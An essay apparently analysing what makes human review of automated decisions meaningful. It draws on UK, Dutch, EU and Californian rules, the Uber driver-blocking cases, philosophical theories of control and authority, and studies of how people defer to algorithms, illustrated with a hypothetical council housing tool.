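British law has moved away from the European text. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying Article 22A's test of meaningful human involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22B keeps certain restrictions. Article 22C requires safeguards, including information about the decision and a chance to contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets a minister declare by regulation that particular kinds of case have, or lack, meaningful human involvement.

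The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. For many decisions, an organisation without a meaningful reviewer may now go ahead, but it must inform people and hear their challenges.

The housing tool is a harder case because it reads medical letters. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the restriction on decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health records. The council would need either the applicant's explicit consent to the whole decision, or a contract or law that requires or allows the decision and a condition of substantial public interest. Consent is a doubtful basis when the applicant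 has nowhere to sleep and can hardly refuse. So whether the council can lawfully use the tool this way may still depend on whether the officer is a meaningful reviewer.

### What regulators require of a reviewer

Under the ICO's draft, a person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. All of this applies to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because they leave some cases unchecked. Designing the software does not count as involvement either, since designers finish their work before anyone's case arrives.

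The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft in March 2025 and final guidance that July. The draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), states that it is not a checklist and works largely through questions and examples. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance requires reviewers to consider factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The guidance also covers the interface and reviewers' workloads, understanding of AI and genuine authority to override.

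British and Dutch regulators use almost the same example to explain what they want from a human reviewer. In the ICO's version, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, although the manager may have looked only at the clock data and so might have added very little. In the Dutch draft, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment, which is information the software lacks.

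The Dutch draft also warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge what other information is relevant. It adds that software can limit a reviewer to yes or no where a tailored solution was once possible. A housing officer without the tool might have found the applicant a temporary room and waited for a psychiatric report. If the new screen offers only "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", the officer can change the tool's answer but may still be unable to choose the best one.

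The definition in the California privacy regulator's rules covers technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. This happens when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public housing office.

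The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

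| Test | Power | Knowledge | Work the reviewer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Authority to change the decision | Competence to change it | Consider all relevant data | Revised 2018 |
| Dutch guidance | Genuine authority to override | Understanding of AI | Weigh factors beyond the algorithm's inputs | Final, July 2025 |
| UK guidance | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Review every decision before it takes effect | Draft, March 2026 |
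| California | Authority to make or change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information | Duties from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output | Competence, training, and grasp of the system's limits | Oversee the system in use | Duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The ICO consulted on its draft until 29 May 2026. All five tests require authority and some understanding, and they differ mainly in how much work they require. Article 14 is the weakest on this point because it obliges the supplier to make overriding possible. The American weapons directive similarly requires systems that "allow" a commander to exercise judgement. A tool can comply with Article 14 even if its users accept everything it recommends.

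The table leaves out intentions. Sterz and colleagues found little equivalent in the AI Act and suggested that the prospect of heavy fines might partly make up for this. But fines fall on the organisation, which may be the source of the problem. The Dutch draft gives the example of a firm that assesses insurance claims and instructs its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Even if those reviewers had authority, competence and plenty of time, policyholders would be worse off than with reviewers who were trying to assess claims correctly.

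Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system, such as a button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that operators be able to halt an entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a general fault. The EDPS also considers a system defective if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says it should not be used until it is fixed.

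### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

Ride-hailing drivers have brought some of the main cases on how much human involvement is enough. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims against Uber and Ola. Uber had blocked several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and maintained that staff in Kraków had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court concluded that the human part in the process was not much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before blocking them. The court also ordered Ola to explain how it used automated earnings profiles and fraud scores in decisions about its drivers.

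The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, had found in earlier cases that processing can sometimes count as "solely automated" even when humans are involved, and these rulings fit that pattern. In the Uber case, the court also put the burden on the company to show who worked in Kraków and what those people had read, which the drivers could not have known.

The largest penalty in this area was the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch regulator imposed on Uber in August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022 and deactivated accounts automatically. They blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud and removed them permanently for persistently low ratings. In either case, the driver's income from the platform stopped. The regulator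 found that no human had been involved. It also found that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The case began in France, where a human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator's notice *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026). Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR (The Next Web, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). Uber called the fine disproportionate, described the practices as historic and said it would appeal (Gilbert, 2026, *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority*).

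The regulator found no human involvement at all, so its decision does not settle how much is enough, such as whether an officer who spends four seconds on each file is sufficiently involved. The 2023 ruling is a better guide to that question, because staff did take part and the court still found their part too small. If Uber argues on appeal that people reviewed some of the blocks, the judges may also have to consider whether that review was enough.

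### People whom no reviewer sees

All these tests assume that the case reaches a reviewer. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, pointed out that automated steps may have shaped the case, or removed it, before then. An organisation can have adequate human input in general while software alone handles some people's cases. An early step can also rule out results that a later reviewer would have chosen. It is then unclear which step is "the decision", and whether its significance depends on what could have happened to the person or on what did happen.

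Suppose the council lets its tool refuse the 300 applications with the lowest scores and sends officers the other 700. If 20 of the tool's 100 mistakes are among the 300, officers can catch at most 80. The council could truthfully report that its staff review most applications with great care, even though no officer reviewed those 300. The ICO's approach applies the test to each person's decision, so under it those 300 refusals are solely automated.

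A queue would be harder to classify, because if the tool sends the 300 to the back and officers never reach them, nobody has refused them. The ICO's draft defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. That may be broad enough to include a place in a queue. In its press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, acknowledges that its guidance does not specify when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone substantially, although people who responded to the consultation had asked for a definition.

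In recruitment, likewise, a manager who chooses freely among ten shortlisted candidates cannot change the outcome for the four hundred whom software has already rejected. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions for part of it. The employers did not realise they were doing so, according to the law firm Keystone Law (2026).

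The Dutch tax authority uses software to pick out tax returns for an official to check. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that the authority could do this without a specific law, provided that any significant consequence followed only after meaningful human intervention. The authority also had to guard against discrimination, sufficiently inform the people concerned about the selection, and ensure that being selected had no other serious effects. The regulator reasoned that an ordinary check, or a greater chance that someone finds a mistake in the return, does not normally affect a person significantly. The Dutch government took this to mean that such selections need no special legislation.

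The regulator then asked how the tools worked in practice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation sent to the authority with a request for a plan, gives the answers. The authority had more than 100 selection tools in use, the oldest from about 1994. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15%, and did not know about the rest. The regulator told it to find out whether the reported intervention was meaningful, by which it meant that a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences.

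A lack of human intervention was not necessarily unlawful. Leaving a return unselected normally has no significant effect on the taxpayer. Automatically accepting a return as filed and issuing the tax assessment does have a legal effect, but Dutch law can permit this if no profiling is involved and the safeguards are adequate. The regulator found no exception that applied to significant automated decisions based on profiling. It also rejected the idea that human review after the decision could make such a tool lawful.

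Its condition about other serious effects addresses part of the difficulty that Binns and Veale raised. The regulator worried that the rules might repeatedly select chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high medical deductions. It cited a 2023 court case in which the system had selected a woman's return because the authority had corrected an earlier one and her deductions for care and transport were high for her income. An inspector could examine each of her returns with an open mind and accept every figure, and the software could still select her the following year. The inspector can change her tax assessment but may have no power to change the rule that leads to her repeated selection.

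## The view that a system is under control when it responds to human reasons

Some philosophers hold that a process is under human control when the process as a whole responds to the right human reasons and someone involved understands it well enough to answer for it. The person at the end of the process need not be able to refuse. The Dutch tax inspector, for example, cannot change the selection rule, but colleagues wrote it. If they understood whom the rule would select, and it selects the people they had good reason to check, these philosophers would say that the selection is under human control even though no inspector controls it.

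Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed this view to deal with "responsibility gaps". Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines these as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Abbink and colleagues use the term more loosely, for harm that is inherently difficult to attribute to anyone. Unlike Veluwenkamp's definition, theirs covers cases where somebody is responsible but nobody can work out who.

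### Guiding a car that can only turn right

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their idea of control from *Responsibility and Control*, a 1998 book by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Its central distinction is between guidance control and regulative control, which Fischer (1997) explains in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* with the example of a car. A driver turns the wheel to the right and the car goes right. The driver doesn't know that the steering has a fault and that the car would have gone right even if the driver had tried to turn left. Fischer says that this driver has guidance control, because the driver steers the car to the right, but lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else. The two normally go together, so people rarely need to tell them apart.

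Fischer's guidance control requires that an action come from the person's own "mechanism", such as ordinary deliberation, and that this mechanism respond to reasons. Moving one's own body is not enough, since someone acting on a phobia does that too. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it the same, change the reasons, and ask what the person would do. The mechanism is weakly responsive if at least one possible reason would lead the person to act differently, and strongly responsive if every sufficient reason to act differently would.

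Fischer settles on a moderate standard between these. The person must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern and be able to act on at least one of them. A housing officer who would accept an applicant with epilepsy, but considers a stroke or heart failure irrelevant, is weakly responsive and fails the moderate standard. An officer who recognises all three as reasons, but is sometimes too lazy to act on them, can pass it.

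The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt both requirements to the combination of people and machine.

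The tracking condition requires a system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. The test again concerns what would happen if things were different, an idea taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In one example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

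The council's tool could have the same fault. Suppose it responds to the length of an applicant's medical letter, because it has learned that vulnerable applicants tend to have long ones. Length is not a reason to house someone, though the tool might still give the right answer in 900 cases out of 1,000. It would classify a dying man as "not vulnerable" if his doctor wrote two lines, and as "vulnerable" if the doctor had written more.

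Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, policy-makers or legislators rather than the officer's. That seems right in the housing office, where the tool should ignore an officer's dislike of an applicant's manner. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. A council that deliberately set its tool to refuse as many people as possible would also control it.

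The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

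The same person must have both parts of this understanding. Suppose the supplier's programmers know that the tool cannot read handwriting, but assume that any mistake is the council's business. The officers know that applicants will blame them, but think the tool reads everything. No one then meets the tracing condition, although everyone has acted in good faith. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap of this kind between programmers and military commanders. They want tracing to help prevent harm as well as find someone to blame, because a person who understands both the tool's limits and their own responsibility can prevent the harm and has a motive to do so.

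### Two housing offices

In one council, the head of housing has tested the tool on pairs of files that differ in a single medical fact and found that the answer changes when the law requires it to. She knows about the handwriting problem and sends those files to a doctor. She also accepts that she must answer for wrongful refusals. The officer prints and signs the remaining letters, and the screen offers no other option. The tool responds to the reasons that Parliament and the courts laid down, and its results trace back to the head of housing, so both conditions hold even though the officer cannot refuse. Data protection law would probably class these decisions as solely automated.

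In another council, the tool bases its recommendations on the length of the letters. The supplier knows this and expects officers to catch the mistakes. The officers accept that they are answerable for their decisions, but believe that the tool assesses letters as a doctor would. They have an override button, a supportive manager and time to review cases, but they seldom override the tool because nothing looks wrong. Every officer is able to refuse a recommendation, yet neither condition for control is met.

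The second office as a whole might track vulnerability without any change to its software if the officers read the letters and corrected the tool, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. On their account, the power to override the tool matters for what people do with it. Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, hold that every effective reviewer must have the power to make a difference.

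The account also allows a person to exercise control well before the system acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that careful planning can sometimes be enough, though they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough to plan. They also think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Their example is a pilot who must make sure before take-off that the cockpit will allow a necessary manoeuvre. By the same reasoning, an officer who takes the job without asking how to correct the tool may later bear some responsibility, if the supplier and the council have made it reasonably easy to find out.

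### Whether responsibility requires another option

People who have done harm often say they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this excuse with the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. If the principle is true, guidance control without regulative control is not enough for moral responsibility.

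The overnight program in the previous section adapts Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample to this principle. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* retells a version in which Jones acts for his own reasons, and Black would step in only if Jones were clearly about to decide otherwise.

One reply, described in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given that sign, so he had a small alternative. This may preserve the principle as worded, but a moment of hesitation would not help an applicant.

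Copp (1997), in *Defending the principle of alternate possibilities*, defends the principle specifically for blame, with an argument that relies on the maxim that "ought" implies "can". Roughly, to blame an officer for a refusal is to say that the officer ought to have done something else, which makes little sense if nothing else was possible. This more serious reply leaves room for the view that Jones owns his decision in some other way, and it fits the common feeling that it is unfair to discipline someone for failing to do what their employer had made impossible.

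Fischer's own cases suggest a different limit on Frankfurt's argument. In one, John sees a child drowning and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Sharks he doesn't know about would have killed him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Similarly, suppose a housing officer carelessly refuses a sick man housing, and a manager would have reversed any acceptance. The officer is responsible for the careless refusal, but perhaps not for the man's homelessness.

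Fischer reports a test from the philosophers Randolph Clarke and Alison McIntyre that gives this result. The test is whether the person would have succeeded if they had decided to act and tried, and the officer would not have. Fischer's own test is harder to apply here because it excludes events that did not happen but would have produced the same outcome another way, and the manager's reversal may be one of them.

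Frankfurt's argument also depends on the obstacle playing no part in what the person does. Jones meets this condition because he has never heard of Black. Real officers usually know which of their decisions a manager will reverse, and if they stop reading files for that reason, the obstacle has helped cause the refusal. Frankfurt's argument then gives no reason to treat them as if they had decided freely.

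### What the applicant is owed

Even if Frankfurt is right about blame, the applicant may have a separate complaint. Imagine a jury listens carefully to the evidence and convicts, while the judge has privately decided to imprison the defendant whatever the verdict. The jurors are responsible for their verdict, but most people would still say the defendant did not get a fair trial, because he was entitled to a hearing that could have ended in his release.

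The housing applicant can argue in the same way that the council owes her a live judgement, meaning that somebody should consider her case now and that person's conclusion should count. This claim concerns how the council treats her, so it would hold even if the head of housing were fully responsible for every refusal. A live judgement also matters in practice, because rules that legislators and designers settled years ago can respond only to the reasons those people foresaw. Another applicant, for example, may cope with his illness only because of a neighbour who is about to move away, and the designers may not have thought to include that in the form.

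Defenders of tracking can accept the practical point. If the neighbour's departure is a relevant reason, a system that cannot respond to it fails the tracking condition, and the council needs a person who can. The applicant's claim goes further, since it would hold even if the software responded perfectly to every relevant reason. This is harder to justify in general, because nobody seems wronged when a computer works out from their date of birth that they are old enough for a pension. The claim is more plausible when a decision requires someone to evaluate a person's circumstances and a great deal depends on the result, as in the housing case.

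### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

Tracking and tracing describe whole systems and give an engineer little to work from. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Zgonnikov and colleagues propose four more practical properties:

- **An explicit moral domain.** Designers specify the situations in which the system may operate, including what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and keep the software within those limits.
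- **Compatible representations.** People and software work with matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. In recruitment, for example, employers, applicants and software need to mean the same thing by "competence".
- **Ability and authority that match responsibility.** People can influence the system enough to act on the responsibility they bear.
- **Explicit links to human decisions.** People who make morally significant choices about the system know that they are answerable for them, and anyone investigating a harm can find the choices that led to it.

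The property of matching is the most useful for judging a reviewer's position. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work on human-machine systems, and it amounts to

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. Suppose an officer may overturn any of the tool's 1,000 recommendations but can properly examine only 200. The officer then has authority over 800 cases they can't properly examine, and a council that blames them for a mistake in one of those cases holds them responsible for too much. The paper's own example is a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the software's recommendations.

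A council could satisfy the inequality by reducing an officer's ability, authority and responsibility together. An officer who only prints letters cannot change the result, has no authority over it and, if the council is fair, has no responsibility for it. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues insist that some person, such as an engineer, a user or a manager, must be responsible. The formula therefore protects officers from unfair blame, but the council cannot use it to decide whether an officer or somebody more senior should be in control.

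The list came from structured brainstorming among engineers, designers and philosophers, not from comparing systems that had the properties with systems that lacked them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each of the four properties necessary but do not think that all four together are sufficient. They treat the properties as matters of degree and leave open how much of each a system needs. They acknowledge that their requirement for explicit links may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires a person with the right understanding but no record connecting that person to each result.

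### When the reasons do not settle the answer

A tool can respond straightforwardly to the relevant reasons only if those reasons point to an answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that they often do not. He is concerned with choices in which the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. An example from the philosopher Joseph Raz is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. For most people, a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice, as it would if the careers were exactly equal in value.

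Kozlovski considers three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track. Designers could limit it to good reasons, or to reasons within an explicit moral domain, but the remaining reasons may still not determine a choice. They could also rank reasons on a scale by how closely each bears on the system's behaviour, but Kozlovski suspects that this would mean inventing a unit of measurement. He imagines software that advises an officer on how to deal with mutinous soldiers. Commanders' responses to mutiny have ranged from negotiation to execution, and he thinks it absurd to calculate the best one by adding up the weights of reasons.

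The housing example has so far defined a mistake as an answer that a careful assessor would not have reached, which avoids this difficulty. But careful assessors may disagree about whether someone is "significantly more vulnerable" than an ordinary person who becomes homeless. Suppose either answer would be reasonable in 60 of the council's 1,000 cases. The tool still recommends one answer in each, so whoever set its weights has in effect decided those 60 cases, and an officer checking them for mistakes would find none.

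This also complicates tracing, because responsibility can mean several things. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability (being open to blame), answerability (being able to explain and justify the decision) and attributability (having made a decision that expresses one's own values). He applies them to a case adapted from Baum and colleagues, in which a manager, Herbert, rejects an applicant, April, on the advice of accredited hiring software. The software is biased against Black women, which Herbert has no reason to suspect and no way to discover. Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination in any of the three senses.

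Software that explained its recommendations would probably solve Herbert's problem where the explanation revealed a bad reason, but it helps less when there are good reasons on both sides. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient and cites that patient's age and general health. The doctor can check that these are acceptable reasons, which Kozlovski thinks may be enough for accountability. But the explanation does not show why the other patient, who has different things in his favour, should go without. The doctor cannot fully justify the choice, and she did not make the value judgement behind it.

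She may also have no obvious grounds to object, since the recommendation is reasonable. Kozlovski worries that perplexed reviewers will let such recommendations stand. A reviewer could therefore be attentive, competent and free to refuse, and still leave every open question to the software. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to clinical decision support, includes a similar complaint in its full title: "the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road".

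Designers could make the software abstain when the reasons do not settle the answer, so that a person has to choose. This would work well if it sent the officer 60 cases out of 1,000, but if it sent 600 the council would have little use for the tool. If the software does not abstain, Kozlovski thinks reviewers need to know what trade-offs the designers built in. A council could also openly adopt a rule, such as accepting every applicant in a doubtful case. The tool could then track the council's reason, and applicants could challenge it. Kozlovski presents his objection as a gap in the theory and leaves the solution to later work. A rule of this kind looks like a partial solution. It would not give the doctor or the officer a decision of their own, though it would treat similar cases alike, which individual judgements might not.

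### A crash that no one could prevent

Tracing requires someone who understands that others may hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system may be outside human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are their own, even when their legal duties are strict. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment on how restrictive decision support affects this feeling.

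The final sample was 274 people recruited online, who watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each flight the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others as unsafe. In the first nine flights, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

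People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. People with one action also decided faster and more accurately, as one would expect when the software had removed every wrong answer. Having two options instead of six did not significantly improve accuracy.

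Participants with only one available action were in much the same position as a reviewer who can approve or reject a recommendation but has no alternative to choose. Across all groups, participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. Participants who could formally refuse but had no workable alternative felt less responsible than those who could choose between two actions.

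But nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash. People with six actions were like John on the beach, because they seemed to have a choice but could not change the outcome. If their ratings were about that crash, they felt more responsible than people with one action, even though neither group could have avoided it. The ratings may also reflect earlier flights, because people with more options made more mistakes in the first nine flights and may have had those crashes in mind. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The statement also did not mention moral responsibility, so some participants may have taken it to be about causal responsibility.

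Whether reviewers feel responsible is therefore useful evidence about one part of tracing, whether they realise they may have to answer for the result. Reviewers who feel no responsibility may also be less inclined to check. But feeling responsible does not show that they had the knowledge or power to be responsible, and someone who had both is not excused by the lack of that feeling. An employer could probably strengthen the feeling by adding a second button that does nothing useful, and *Don't blame me* warns designers against such pseudo-choices. The paper also asks whether the law should require human oversight where people perform best with no real choice. In this experiment, their better performance without a real choice depended on software that was always right in the first nine flights, and on participants who were not trained to oversee drones.

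## The view that people should usually follow the more reliable system

People in the drone experiment performed best when the software left them only one action and that action was correct. This result matters to anyone who cares mainly about accuracy. If a system is right more often than the person who reviews it, a reviewer who often refuses its recommendations will make more wrong decisions, and the people those decisions affect will bear the consequences.

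Suppose the housing tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, as before, and an officer working alone is right in 800. If the officer overrides the tool whenever they disagree, every decision matches the officer's own judgment, so the council gets 800 decisions right, 100 fewer than if it had always followed the tool.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an influential account of when people should do as somebody else directs instead of what they themselves think best. He was writing mainly about governments and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out three claims that make up his "service conception":

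- **Normal justification.** One person normally has authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that apply to them by following the first person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
- **Dependence.** The directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives them.
- **Pre-emption.** A directive excludes and replaces that person's own reasons for and against the action. It does not simply join them on the scales.

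Pre-emption is the surprising claim, but the housing office example shows why someone might accept it. An officer who treats the recommendation as one more consideration alongside the medical letters counts those letters twice, because the tool has already processed them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, known as correlation neglect. In the model, when the person's information overlaps heavily with the system's, the best arrangement is for either the person or the system to decide alone, rather than for the person to decide with the system's help.

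A recommendation of "not vulnerable" is more like a doctor's diagnosis than an order, because it gives people a reason to believe something. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the idea of authority to belief. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) describes her version as a genuine parallel to authority over action.

Stephen Darwall objects that being a better guide does not give anyone a right to be obeyed. A client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the client is not accountable to the adviser for ignoring them. Likewise, if the housing officer has a duty to follow the tool, the officer owes that duty to the applicants, not to the tool.

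### Deference by default

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies pre-emption to AI and then argues against it. The argument for pre-emption is that if a system has a track record of reliably outperforming the user, anything short of full deference, such as balancing its answer against the user's own evidence, risks lowering accuracy.

Lange replies that the user may have a reason the system lacks, and that a good track record encourages people to assume the system has already considered everything. An AI system also shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal a human expert's mistakes. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis in place of their own reasoning is left with a conclusion they do not understand.

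Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but to withhold or revisit that deference in four circumstances:

| Reason to withhold deference | Example in the housing office |
|---|---|
| The case lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable | The supplier tested the tool only on letters in English, and this one is in Polish |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | The officer notices that the tool refuses people with short letters |
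| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | The council's medical adviser thinks the applicant is vulnerable |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The applicant says that the neighbour who cares for him is about to move away |

Lange calls this a "total evidence" view, on which the system's output contributes to the user's reasoning without replacing it. But when a case has none of these four features, the user should defer under the rule, which is close to what pre-emption requires. Raz also allows exceptions. Critics asked how anyone could know when to depart from a directive without doing the deliberation it was meant to replace, and he answered that people should look for clear cases and ignore the rest. In the housing office, the two theories would probably lead to similar practice.

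The default applies only to systems that have sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close. Raz's theory has a similar requirement. As Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. An officer who has seen only the supplier's brochure, for example, does not know that the tool is right 900 times in 1,000.

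### Which recommendations to refuse

Now suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 cases the officer knows a relevant fact that the tool lacks, perhaps from an interview. In those 50 cases the tool is right in 20 and the officer in 45. An officer who overrides the tool only in those cases gives the council

900 − 20 + 45 = 925

right decisions, more than either the tool or the officer would achieve alone.

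In the other 950 cases, the tool is right in 880 and the officer in 755. Each time the officer relies on their own answer in one of these cases, the council makes about 0.13 fewer right decisions on average. If the officer also does this in 190 of them, chosen at random, the gain of 25 right decisions disappears. The freedom to refuse is therefore valuable only if the officer can recognise when to use it.

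In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that most bail judges in one American city did not improve on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. The judges received a recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often overrode it. The researchers compared the share of each judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share the algorithm would have produced while releasing equally many people. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so they estimated this from differences between judges who received cases more or less at random.

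When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% of judges beat it. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so the difference seemed to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. An extra fact therefore helps only if the officer uses it well, as the figure of 45 right answers in 50 assumes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the sample had only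 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

Reviewers may also refuse good advice because they distrust its source. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency called algorithm aversion. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people can show this aversion even when they know that the algorithm is more accurate, and it is often stronger among experts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions as a possible cause that users want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for a machine's errors. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, can lead people to defer to an algorithm against their better judgement. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insights were more valuable and too little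 when those insights were less valuable.

Losing trust after an error is sometimes reasonable, though. An officer who sees the tool reject a dying man because his doctor wrote only two lines has reason to doubt its decisions about every applicant with a short letter. The officer would learn very little from merely coming across one of the 100 mistakes that everybody expected.

### How people and AI perform together

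*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger, but beat the person alone by 0.46 where the person was stronger.

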